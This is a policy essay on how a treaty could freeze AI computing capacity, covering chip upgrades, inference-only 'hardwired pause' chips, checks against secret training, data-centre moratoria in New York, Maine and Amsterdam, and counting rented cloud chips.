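AI hardware has a close equivalent of the SS-19. Nvidia designed the B100, a lower-power relative of the B200, to fit servers built for H100s. Lockwood explains that a server maker can swap the boards without redesigning the power supply or the cooling. Exxact, which sells servers, lists the B100 at 1,800 trillion operations per second and 700 watts in *NVIDIA Blackwell Deployments*. The example site could replace 10,000 H100s with 10,000 B100s, in the same servers and at the same power, and raise its capacity by about 80 per cent. An inspector who counted chips and read the electricity meter would find no change.

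A freeze therefore needs to measure the chips in the slots, and both sides have to sign the same numerical definition of what is measured. SALT I had to count silos because neither government would let inspectors look inside. If a chip treaty lets inspectors read labels and test samples, there is less reason to count slots.

### Whether to allow upgrades within a fixed total

Suppose a freeze caps TPP, and an owner with 10,000 H100s may replace them with 4,395 B200s if inspectors see all the H100s destroyed. The site's capacity stays the same. Should the treaty permit the exchange, or should owners have to keep their H100s until the chips fail?

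The best-supported argument for permitting it is that it saves energy. By Epoch AI's figures, the B200s and their supporting equipment would need 9.1 megawatts instead of 14.7. At full load all year, that saves about 49 gigawatt-hours, and the cap stops the owner from using the saved energy to run more AI chips.

One objection is that making new chips to replace working ones is wasteful. Nvidia estimates that producing a board of eight B200s causes 2,274 kilograms of greenhouse-gas emissions, so the site's 550 boards would account for about 1,250 tonnes. The electricity saving would make up for that within a year if the site's power caused more than about 26 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and power from gas or coal causes many times as much. (The estimate leaves out the rest of the server, but that is unlikely to reverse the result.)

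The security argument for newer chips is more mixed. Nvidia says the H100 was the first chip of its kind with confidential computing, which isolates a customer's data and programs in a protected environment. Nvidia's *Blackwell Datasheet* (2025) advertises stronger protection in the newer generation. Better protection could prevent theft of a model's weights, but it could also stop an inspector from seeing what the chip is doing.

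The stronger security argument for allowing upgrades is that new chips could add features that current chips lack. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that would help inspectors check what the chips are being used for. They expect these mechanisms to permit more safe uses of AI chips with fewer inspections. If some of them require new hardware, a ban on upgrades would leave inspectors dependent on physical access for as long as the old chips lasted.

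The weakest argument owners will make for upgrades is that they need newer chips because nobody makes the old ones. Sales figures partly support this. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that American purchases of the H200 have largely levelled off since buyers moved to more advanced chips in early 2025. But it also notes that the H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and advanced packaging as the Blackwell chips, so the older model could probably stay in production.

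#### Fewer chips to hide

The main argument against upgrades is that they make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues consider their limits on training verifiable partly because frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Each new generation of chips reduces the number needed.

A secret cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, running at full rated speed, would reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Building it would take 1,000 H100s on 125 boards, or 440 B200s on 55 boards. At 32 kilograms each, the B200 boards would weigh less than two tonnes in total. The B200 cluster would also use 38 per cent less electricity than the H100 cluster, so its power consumption would be harder to detect. The proposed allowance of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would cover only seven B200s.

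Supporters of upgrades can reply that fewer chips are also easier to track, since the site would have 4,395 serial numbers instead of 10,000. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of the chips, the missing capacity would be about 100 H100-equivalents either way. That reply works for errors that grow with the number of chips, such as faulty records, but not for smuggling, because a lorry full of B200 boards carries more than twice the computing power of one full of H100 boards. On balance the objection is sound, though banning upgrades at declared sites would do little about the B200s that already exist.

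#### A market for the next generation

Upgrades would also give chipmakers a reason to keep developing better chips. If every owner could switch to the latest model within its ceiling, Nvidia could sell the whole world a new set of chips each generation. The counted capacity would stay constant while the chips became more powerful and easier to hide. If the treaty collapsed, factories would already be making the newest model, so a country attempting breakout could expand much faster than if it had to restart from older designs.

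A treaty could meet much of this objection by allowing upgrades only to models that were on sale on the baseline date. The 2026 export rule similarly covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the government published it. Under such a treaty, the example site could switch to B200s and save the electricity, but chipmakers could not sell their next generation of chips to any site under the freeze.

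The treaty would need one way to add models to the approved list, since a chip with built-in monitoring would be a new model. The treaty's technical body could admit such a chip if tests showed that it had no more processing speed, memory or link speed than a chip already on the list. Both sides should have to consent to each addition. CNAS points out that the American government can change its export rule at any time, and a list that one party could extend alone would not restrain that party's chipmakers.

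## Replacing training chips with chips that only run models

Governments could also use a list of approved chip models to change what the world's AI hardware can do. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper proposing that factories stop making training-capable chips, which developers can practically use to train new frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Nautilus describes the result as a ten-year pause on training, built into the technology.

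Three of the authors, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in an article that Mint published in English and Vanguardia in Spanish, as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Their "hardwired pause" has four steps:

1. Factories stop producing training-capable chips.
2. Governments register the existing chips and check that nobody is training frontier models on them.
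3. Factories start producing inference-only chips.
4. Owners give up their training-capable chips as the new ones arrive.

The authors think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They assume the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other is pausing. Holliday told Nautilus that the United States could also pause alone for a time, which might interest China. Some training-capable chips could stay in use at internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would have to declare their work and keep it transparent.

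### What training needs that inference doesn't

When a model answers a question, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and multiplies them by numbers that represent the text. Each pass through the weights produces one token, which is a word or part of a word.

Training starts with the same kind of pass. The chip then compares the model's output with the right answer and works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. It uses these corrections, called the gradient, to update the weights, then starts again. As a rule of thumb, inference takes two operations per weight for each token, and training takes six.

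| For a model with a trillion weights | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Minimum memory | 2 terabytes (25 H100s) | 16 terabytes (200 H100s) |
| Weights that change at each step | None | All |
| Traffic between servers | Mostly text | Gradients of about 2 terabytes per step |

Training needs eight times as much memory as running a model because the usual method stores 16 bytes for each weight: the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages of past gradients. Training also needs fast links between GPUs because none can start the next step until all of them have shared their results, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains.

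Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training needs. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplication, so a designer can't remove that. Instead, the chip could work only with 4-bit numbers, which have 16 possible values. Most training updates are too small to move a weight from one value to the next, so the chip would round them away. Designers could also make the memory that holds the weights very slow to rewrite. This would hardly affect an operator who loads a new model once a month, but it would slow training, which rewrites the weights many thousands of times. Slow links between servers would have a similar effect. Finally, the chip could be built to load only models with a regulator's digital signature.

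Chipmakers already sell chips for inference, but most would not qualify as inference-only. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes one recent TPU, Trillium, as focused on inference, but that doesn't mean it can't train models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* calls Nvidia's H20 a loophole in American export controls, because the controls aimed to restrict training and left China with a good inference chip. The H20 is still an ordinary GPU, and a developer with enough of them can train a model. A treaty would therefore have to define inference-only chips as chips that cannot train models, regardless of how they are marketed.

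### Building one model into the chip

The strictest kind of inference-only chip runs a single model. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes such a chip, with the weights built into the circuit. An ordinary chip fetches a weight of 0.5 from memory and multiplies by it, while a hardwired chip has a circuit that can only multiply by 0.5. Nobody can train a model on a hardwired chip, because changing a weight would mean making a new chip.

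Hardwired chips can also be very fast because they don't have to read the model's weights from memory, although they still need some memory for the conversation. An H100 has to read all the weights for each token it generates for a single user. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, and an H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 21 milliseconds and the user gets at most 48 tokens per second.

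One company, Taalas, already makes hardwired chips. According to *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas changes only two of about 100 metal layers to build in a different model, and can have the new chip ready in roughly two months. If that is right, inspectors could approve the common design once and then check the two changed layers for each new model.

Eichengreen and colleagues say the market for chips hardwired to run one model is limited because frontier models go out of date so quickly. During a pause, a model would stay current for years, so such a chip would be a safer purchase, but it would also tie the buyer to one developer. Eichengreen and colleagues warn in Mint that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their market power. If a hardwired model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, its developer couldn't retrain it, so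 owners would have to filter its answers or scrap the chips.

### Counting only the capacity to train

Under a freeze on total capacity, an owner who replaces an H100 with a faster chip is expanding. Under a hardwired pause, the limit applies to training capacity, and total capacity may grow. Suppose the owner of the example site exchanges 2,000 H100s a year for inference-only chips, one for one, and each new chip does three times as much inference as an H100. (The factor of three is only an illustration.)

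| Year | H100s left | Inference-only chips | Inference capacity, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

After five years, the site can serve three times as many users but can no longer train a frontier model. Each replacement has reduced the quantity the treaty limits.

Governments would have to require these exchanges, because most of the H100s would probably still work after ten years. Phasing out 20 million H100-equivalents in five years means replacing four million a year, about as many as chipmakers sold in the last quarter of 2025, so factories could make enough replacements once the designs were ready.

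The plan would also settle several of the earlier disputes about replacement. A hospital with one dead H100 could install one inference-only chip without saving up credits, and inspectors wouldn't have to check whether the H100 had really failed. They would still have to see it destroyed, which would matter even more than in an ordinary freeze because any H100 that wasn't destroyed would be one of a shrinking number of chips that can train models.

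### How many chips a cheat would need

Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas. The Mint article estimates that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, a cheat would also have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers.

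If Astra's chips were Blackwells, 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100s. Running for five months at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than a thousand times the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so cheating on a hardwired pause would be much harder to hide than exceeding that limit.

Fithian adds that China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 support this only if smuggled chips are left out. Including the median estimate of smuggled chips, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI was using. To repeat the Astra run in secret, China would have had to divert about a seventh of those chips for five months.

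Researchers might fail to trace about a million H100-equivalents, which is equal to four Astra clusters. These chips probably belong to many different owners, so no single cheat could use them all. But Eichengreen and colleagues accept that countries might not sustain a pause unless the census of existing chips is comprehensive enough.

A cheat would also need fewer chips as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to match Astra halved every two years, a run that took 100,000 chips at the start of the pause would take about 3,100 after ten years. If it halved every year, about 100 chips would be enough. Because researchers test new training methods by training models, a pause should slow this progress, but it wouldn't stop it. I think this is the weakest point in the ten-year timetable, and the proposal itself makes the timetable's length depend on this progress.

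#### Turning inference chips back into training chips

Holliday says that even a large number of inference-only chips would not allow efficient training. How inefficient they would have to be depends on how many there are:

training capacity = remaining training-capable chips + r × inference-only capacity

Here r is the fraction of an inference-only chip's capacity that a determined owner could recover for training. If the world had 60 million H100-equivalents of these chips and r were 1 per cent, they would provide 600,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity, more than two Astra clusters. If r were 0.1 per cent, they would provide 60,000. No single owner would control all the chips, but a design that removes 99 per cent of a chip's training capacity might not be good enough for a pause in which inference keeps growing.

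Removing the circuits for the backward pass would not guarantee a low r, because some training methods don't use a backward pass. A developer can change the weights slightly at random, run the model, and keep the change if the answers improve. This wastes a lot of computation, but all of it is inference. A chip with fixed weights prevents this completely, and a chip that requires signed models prevents it as long as nobody breaks the lock.

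### Reinforcement learning runs mostly on inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model's weights to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. A developer evading the freeze could therefore generate the attempts on permitted inference chips and use a much smaller number of hidden training chips for the updates.

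The Mint article doesn't discuss this problem, but its design would largely solve it. The attempts should come from the model in training, or a recent version of it, and that model changes with every update. A chip that runs only approved models can't load the new versions. A general inference chip that accepts any weights can, so slow links and missing circuits are not enough, and the treaty would also have to control which models the chips run.

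Even then, a cheat could use an approved model to generate millions of solutions, keep the best, and train a hidden model on them. The hidden model could learn to solve problems on the first attempt that the approved model solves only once in a hundred attempts. It might eventually surpass the approved model, though this would probably be slower than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the approved model never improves.

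### More capability without any training

A model can often do better with more computing power when it runs, because it can reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best one. Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect of this extra inference on governance depends on whether companies use it to improve the models they deploy or as part of training in the lab. A hardwired pause targets the second use and would encourage the first.

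Holliday says the pause would prevent AI systems from improving themselves by training new models. But after five years, the owner of the example site could still run three times as many copies of an existing model, or run each copy for three times as long. Some of those copies could search for better training methods or design better chips for use when the pause ends.

This objection seems correct to me, and redesigning the chip would not answer it. If governments want to stop new frontier models from arriving, they can let inference grow. If they want to hold the total power of AI systems constant, they also need a ceiling on inference capacity, which would bring back the earlier problems of measuring replacement chips. A looser ceiling, such as one that lets inference capacity double every two years, might be a reasonable compromise.

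### The years before the new chips arrive

*AI baked into silicon* says that custom chips normally take years. The two months quoted for Taalas is the time it takes to put another model on an existing design. Google's history is slightly more hopeful. It announced its first TPU, an inference chip, in May 2016 and was running its first training supercomputer 12 months later, but work on the supercomputer was already well under way when Google announced the chip.

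Stopping the production of training-capable chips before their successors are ready would shrink the existing stock only slightly, because few chips would fail within two or three years. It would do more harm to companies that had planned to expand. Governments might reduce that harm by starting to develop the new chips before they halt production of the old ones, but they would have to limit purchases until the halt, or owners would stock up.

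Factories that make inference-only chips could probably also make training-capable ones, so inspectors would have to monitor production closely. Fithian acknowledges that the new chips will take time and that governments need a plan for existing chips in the meantime.

### Checking the chips that already exist

The interim plan could also be an alternative to new hardware. Owners would keep their H100s, and inspectors would check that the chips run only inference. Lifland and colleagues propose a similar stopgap that would require companies to use all their computing power for inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in such checks and notes that a plan called AI 2040 would begin with them and allow verified training later. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing power between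 training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

The simplest method is to slow the connections between servers. A rack with the capacity of about 100 H100s needs to take in only about 20 kilobytes of text per second to serve its users. If inspectors limited the rack's connection to 100 kilobytes per second, sending a 10-gigabyte gradient would take 28 hours. Training a frontier model takes at least a thousand updates, so sending the gradients alone would take more than three years.

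However, developers can train with much less communication. They can compress gradients about a hundredfold with little loss, or train separate models on separate racks and merge them every few days. Reinforcement learning is again the biggest problem. If the owner of the example site had 10,000 declared H100s and another 500 in a secret building, the declared chips could generate attempts while the hidden ones calculated the updates. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 3-gigabyte section of the updated model would reach a declared rack in about eight hours, which is probably fast enough.

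Stopping this would take stricter checks. With today's algorithms, any one of the following would probably make secret training impractical.

| Check | Threshold | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the chips are busy with declared work | Covers more than 95 per cent of computation | Generating attempts on declared chips |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | Loading updated models onto declared chips |
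| Recomputing a sample of outputs | Leaves less than 0.01 per cent of traffic unexplained | Sending the attempts to the hidden chips |

Under the 95 per cent threshold, the owner of the example site could use fewer than 500 declared chips for secret work, which is no more than the number it has already hidden. Memory wipes work because a rack that is wiped every minute can receive only 6 megabytes between wipes. To cheat, the owner would have to split a 100-gigabyte model into more than 16,000 independent pieces, and it isn't clear that such a model would perform well.

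Inspectors recompute outputs by running the declared model on the same questions and comparing the answers. Small differences occur even when the operator is honest, and early prototypes left about 1 per cent of the traffic unexplained. A dishonest developer can hide the model's best attempts in that 1 per cent, because reinforcement learning still works when most attempts are thrown away. The unexplained share needs to be a hundred times smaller, at 0.01 per cent, so that only one attempt in 10,000 could be hidden this way.

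Inspectors could probably get some of these checks working within about a year. Developers might need another year or more to find algorithms that evade them, or much less if AI systems do the research. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for when governments no longer trust the checks at all: states would switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would also end the economic benefits of inference.

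Verification can start years before a new generation of chips is available and costs owners much less, but it leaves the training hardware in place. A government that expelled the inspectors could reconnect the cables and start training within days. If its training-capable chips had been phased out, it would first have to make new ones.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040. If their computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. Under a hardwired pause, new hardware would add almost nothing to that danger as long as r stayed very small. Verification is therefore a good way to begin a pause, but a ten-year pause would be much safer if governments also replaced the chips.

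## New capacity: extensions, split projects and unfinished sites

Government freezes on AI infrastructure have so far restricted buildings, permits or power connections, but not chips. Governments were worried mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and the towns that host data centres, rather than the pace of AI. They still had to decide when a change to an existing site counts as expansion and what to do about projects already under way. A freeze on chips would raise the same two questions.

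### Making room for chips

An owner can enlarge a data centre by putting up a new building, adding a wing to an old one, filling empty racks or getting a bigger power connection. Filling racks adds chips immediately, while the other three only allow more to be added later. An owner could finish a new hall and leave it empty without breaking a hardware freeze, because the freeze limits only chips.

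Empty halls still pose a risk, because a country with plenty of them connected to the grid could attempt breakout much faster than one that had to build them first. A large data centre takes years to plan and build, whereas CoreWeave can get chips running within weeks of delivery. A long freeze should therefore at least keep a register of halls with far more power than their declared chips can use.

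Owners can also refit an old hall with denser racks. Suppose a site three times the size of our example has 30,000 H100s and uses about 60 megawatts. Each rack holds four eight-chip servers, so there are about 940 racks. If the owner replaced every rack with one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the hall would hold about 67,500 chips. If each were as fast as a B200, the site's capacity would be about 154,000 H100-equivalents, five times what it was. The refitted hall would need 170 to 210 megawatts and new cooling, but it would be no larger. Without any extra power, the owner could install about 21,000 of the new chips and raise capacity by 60 per cent.

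At this site, capacity could grow fivefold under a limit on floor space, by 60 per cent under a limit on power, and not at all under a limit set in H100-equivalents.

### New York's order and the legislature's bill

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which paused some state permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the order covers any group of facilities on "the same site or contiguous sites" that "consume or can consume" that much power. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation must shelve applications for discretionary permits (those that officials may refuse) to build or expand such a site. Applications the department had already judged complete can go ahead.

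The order treats expansion like new construction, but it affects an expansion only when the owner needs a permit it covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) mentions permits for wetlands, air, water and stormwater. A new wing might need several of them. An owner who fills empty racks, or refits a hall without adding backup generators or using more water, probably needs none. Local governments can keep issuing building permits, so a project of any size may avoid the pause if it needs only local approval.

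Our example site uses 18 to 22 megawatts, so the order doesn't apply to it. Its owner could expand to between 23,000 and 28,000 H100s before reaching 50 megawatts. At full rated speed, that many chips would complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 10 to 12 hours.

The order also exempts sites used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. This makes sense if the aim is to protect electricity customers from commercial projects. The same exemption would be a serious loophole in an AI freeze, because a company that trains experimental models could plausibly describe its data centre as a research facility.

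In June, the legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The New York State Senate's text would bar the same department for one year from issuing any permit to a data centre with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. But the bill exempts changes to existing permits, as well as any large data centre that started construction by the date the law takes effect. Every existing site meets that second condition, so an owner could argue that the moratorium doesn't apply to extensions.

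Another clause suggests that legislators expected existing sites to keep growing. It would require the owner of a large site who adds 20 megawatts or more to pay for local improvements such as heat pumps and broadband.

New York's executive order looks stricter than the bill on extensions to existing sites. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) calls the order narrower than the bill, which is true of the size threshold and the bill's many other requirements.

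In early December 2026, the order was in force, but Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed the bill. She had until the end of the year to do so, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Dalban (2026) reported on 2 December, in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, that the bill had not yet reached her desk.

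The order lasts until another state agency finishes a study of data centres' environmental effects, although it is usually called a one-year moratorium. Kosek and Lee (2026) say in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the study is due within 12 months, while Davis Wright Tremaine finds no deadline in the order. Either way, a slow study could extend the pause beyond a year.

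### Maine, Amsterdam and Dublin

Maine's legislature passed a bill that, according to the Maine House Democrats, would have barred the state and its towns from accepting applications for the "development, construction or operation" of data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Because it covered operation, the bill could have stopped a project that needed no new building. The technology company LiquidCool Solutions leases a warehouse with two megawatts of power on a former air force base and has an agreement for another 24, according to The County's *Maine’s proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*. To stay below the limit, the company would have had to take less than 18 of those 24 megawatts.

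CNA, a Singapore news outlet, surveyed similar measures in July 2026. In April 2025, Amsterdam barred new data centres and expansions until at least 2030. Around Dublin, the grid operator effectively blocked new power connections from 2021 until December 2025. Owners who already had a connection could presumably keep it and install faster chips.

The table applies four rules to the 60-megawatt site. The Amsterdam entries assume that "expansion" means a larger building or power supply.

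| Change | New York's order | New York's bill | Amsterdam's bar | Ceiling in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hall next door | Paused if it needs a discretionary state permit | Paused if it counts as a new data centre | Barred | Allowed, but must stay empty or take chips from the old hall |
| New wing | Paused if it needs a discretionary state permit | Probably exempt | Barred | Same as for a new hall |
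| Filling empty racks | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Bigger power connection | Allowed unless it needs a discretionary state permit | Allowed, with local payments if the load rises by 20 megawatts | Probably barred | Allowed |
| Denser racks, same power | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Barred if capacity rises |

The ceiling leads to almost the opposite results from the other three. The existing measures restrict construction because that is what affects the neighbours. An owner who fills a hall's empty racks may add thousands of chips without needing a new building.

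### Three towers below the limit

Since 2022, the Netherlands has restricted very large data centres to two locations. CNA reports that Microsoft nevertheless won approval in January 2026 for a project split into three towers, each below the size threshold.

New York's definition would make it harder to avoid the 50-megawatt threshold by splitting a project. Three 49-megawatt halls on the same plot or adjoining plots would count as one 147-megawatt data centre. But if the developer built them on plots a kilometre apart, each hall would count separately and the order would cover none of them. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can restructure their projects to stay below 50 megawatts. This is ordinary legal advice, and owners would get similar advice under a chip freeze.

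Negotiators could use a longer distance, such as the 10 kilometres in Epoch AI's rule of thumb, but a developer could still build 11 kilometres away. A better rule would count sites together if they share an owner or main user, however far apart they are. It should also count neighbouring sites together if they share a power supply or a private network, in case the owner has put each hall in the name of a different company.

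Splitting a project helps the owner only if small projects are exempt. Under a country-wide ceiling in H100-equivalents, three towers count as much as one big hall with the same chips. But if the exemption for small owners proposed by Scher and colleagues, 16 H100-equivalents, applied to each address, someone with 63 rented flats could house 1,000 H100s. The exemption should apply to each owner's total rather than to each address.

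Owners can also split a project over time. Under the payment clause in New York's bill, three additions of 19 megawatts would total 57 megawatts, but none would reach the 20-megawatt threshold. Officials might treat them as one expansion, but a rule that explicitly required this would be safer. In a freeze, inspectors should compare the site with its original baseline at each addition, not with its size after the previous one.

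### Sites that were half built when the freeze began

A baseline that excludes chips on order is hardest on an owner who has bought land, signed a power contract and poured foundations but has no chips yet.

New York's two measures use different tests for such projects. The order exempts a project if the department had judged its permit application complete by 14 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*), whereas the bill's test is whether construction has begun. Under the order, a developer with a complete application can therefore go ahead without having started work on the site, while one who has spent millions preparing a site may have to wait if the application was incomplete.

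The order's test is easier to check, because the department knows which applications it had judged complete. It is also hard to exploit, because the cut-off was the day of signing. The bill's construction test is vaguer, because somebody would have to decide whether clearing trees or digging a trench is enough. The Business Council of New York State, a lobby group, complains that the scope of the bill's moratorium is "very unclear". The bill's cut-off is the date it takes effect, so developers of projects between 20 and 50 megawatts, which the order doesn't cover, have had since June to start digging.

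Stream Data Centers wants to build a 500-megawatt site in western New York. On the eve of the moratorium, Plug Power announced that it was selling land there to Stream for $142 million (Ashley 2026, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). A land sale meets neither test, because it is neither a complete permit application nor construction. In December, Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers* said the project would show whether the state's restrictions can influence developments already going through local permitting. If Stream's customers filled the site with B200s, it would hold roughly 365,000 to 455,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2024.

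Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a data centre moratorium bill in April 2026 because it didn't exempt an unfinished project in the town of Jay. She supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill with that exemption, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. E&E News reports in *Maine Gov. Mills vetoes data center moratorium bill* that Jay had worked for two years on the project, a $550 million data centre at a former paper mill.

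A general exemption for planned projects would have made the moratorium easier to pass, but it could defeat the purpose of a chip freeze. DLA Piper reports that New York's grid operator had requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre connections in May 2026. If developers built all of that and filled it with H100s, they would install between 5.4 and 6.8 million chips, around 30 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. Many of these requests will never lead to a building, but they cover only one American state, and newer chips would raise the total in H100-equivalents.

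A short list of named projects, like the one Mills wanted, is much safer. The Washington Naval Treaty and SALT I made similar allowances for unfinished ships and missile launchers.

A chip freeze could follow the naval treaty, under which the United States had to scrap an old ship for each one it finished. The owner of a half-built hall could finish it, but would have to fill it with chips from older halls or buy allowances from other owners. Investors who had counted on new chips would still lose money, and governments might have to compensate some of them. If negotiators did grant extra capacity to a named project, they should state it in H100-equivalents, because an exemption for "the 100-megawatt project at Jay" would allow more computing power with each new generation of chips.

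The exemption also needs rules for what happens during construction. Kosek and Lee point out that New York's order doesn't address renewing permits for projects that have already started, and advise developers to ask the department how it will handle renewals. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that later changes to a project could require further environmental review. In a treaty, a renewal should be automatic if the declared capacity hasn't changed, and any increase should count as expansion.

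### What megawatts are good for

Even if a freeze sets its limit in computing capacity, power is useful for finding sites. Developers have to request a grid connection long before they install chips, and a 50-megawatt supply is hard to hide.

Kosek and Lee report that New York's order lets the department require applicants to declare in writing whether their project is a data centre, so a developer can't avoid the pause by calling it something else. Under a chip freeze, governments could ask for the same declaration from anyone who wants a grid connection above one megawatt, the size at which a facility starts to count as a data centre under New York's bill. One megawatt would run about 450 to 570 H100s with their cooling. Inspectors would still have to find smaller clusters in other ways, and would miss sites that generate their own electricity unless the rule also covered private power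 plants.

### Expanding a chip factory

American officials have also had to distinguish the normal operation of chip factories from their expansion. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises companies that make chips in the United States, but bars recipients from materially expanding advanced chip production in China or other "countries of concern" for ten years.

The Commerce Department's rules of September 2023 define a material expansion as an increase of more than 5 per cent in an existing plant's capacity. The increase must come from a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space, or from a series of such additions. The limit is 10 per cent for existing plants that make older kinds of chip. The department measures capacity in wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips.

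Officials add a company's expansions together and compare the total with the capacity recorded in its agreement, so an owner can't avoid the 5 per cent limit by expanding in small steps. Three additions of 2 per cent would exceed it. But the rule doesn't count growth from better machines in the same space, and a wafer count doesn't show whether the chips on each wafer have become faster. If a data-centre freeze copied this definition, the owner of our 60-megawatt site could fill every rack with newer chips, because that would add no space to the building.

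The 5 per cent margin is also too large for a world freeze, since 5 per cent of the world's AI chips is a million H100-equivalents. Some margin is reasonable for factories because their output varies. The capacity of a data centre doesn't vary in this way, so a ceiling on it needs hardly any margin.

The American policy on Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China covers upgrades as well as expansion. The two South Korean companies make memory chips there and depend on American tools, which a standing authorisation let them import without individual licences. In August 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the authorisation at the end of the year. It planned to license what the existing plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. In late December, Reuters reported that the United States had granted both companies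 annual licences to import chipmaking tools in 2026.

This policy raises the same difficulty as the case of the 500 failed H100s. If a machine in a Chinese plant wears out and its maker now sells only a better model, replacing it both keeps the plant running and upgrades it. A licensing office can decide such cases one by one. With annual licences, it can also review a year's requests together, which makes it harder for a company to present an expansion as a series of repairs.

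A freeze could use annual approvals for data centres too. Each owner would submit a list of the chips it expected to replace, and inspectors would compare the list with the previous year's certified failures. Washington can impose its terms on the Korean companies because they need American tools, but the United States and China would be unlikely to let each other decide what counts as a repair. They would need a joint body to approve the lists, or a rule precise enough to leave little to judgement.

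## Cloud rentals and the movement of capacity between users

An inspector can approve every new chip in a building without knowing who uses them. A company that has reached its ceiling can get more computing power without installing anything, by renting chips that someone else has already declared.

Customers of a cloud company upload programs and data over the internet, and the company runs them on its servers and returns the results. The company buys the chips, repairs them and pays for the electricity. It charges by the hour, or under a contract that reserves a block of servers for months or years. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that cloud companies already meter each customer's use for billing and could, in principle, cut off access in real time.

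A chip, its owner and its user can therefore be in different countries. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal covered 32 GB200 racks and was worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, so Indonesia's stock grew to meet demand from China.

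### Three ways to charge a rented chip

Call the company that owns the chips and rents them out the host, and the company that decides which programs they run the user. A treaty could count a rented chip in three ways:

- The host rule charges it to the host.
- The user rule charges it to the user, and charges idle chips to their host.
- The double rule charges it to both.

Suppose firms A and B each have a ceiling of 100,000 chips and own that many, and B rents half of its chips to A.

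| Rule | A's count | B's count | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | Both comply |
| User | 150,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | A is 50,000 over |
| Double | 150,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | A is 50,000 over |

The world has 200,000 chips before and after the deal, but A now controls 150,000 of them. Under the host rule, capacity has only moved. That rule suits a treaty that limits the world's stock of chips or the number in each country. Under the user rule, A has expanded, which suits a treaty meant to limit what any one developer can do.

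A could comply with the user rule by renting 50,000 of its own chips to somebody else. That wouldn't help under the double rule, because the chips would still count toward A's limit as their host. The double rule also produces a total 50,000 higher than the number of chips that exist, so inspectors would have to subtract rentals before comparing the total with factory records.

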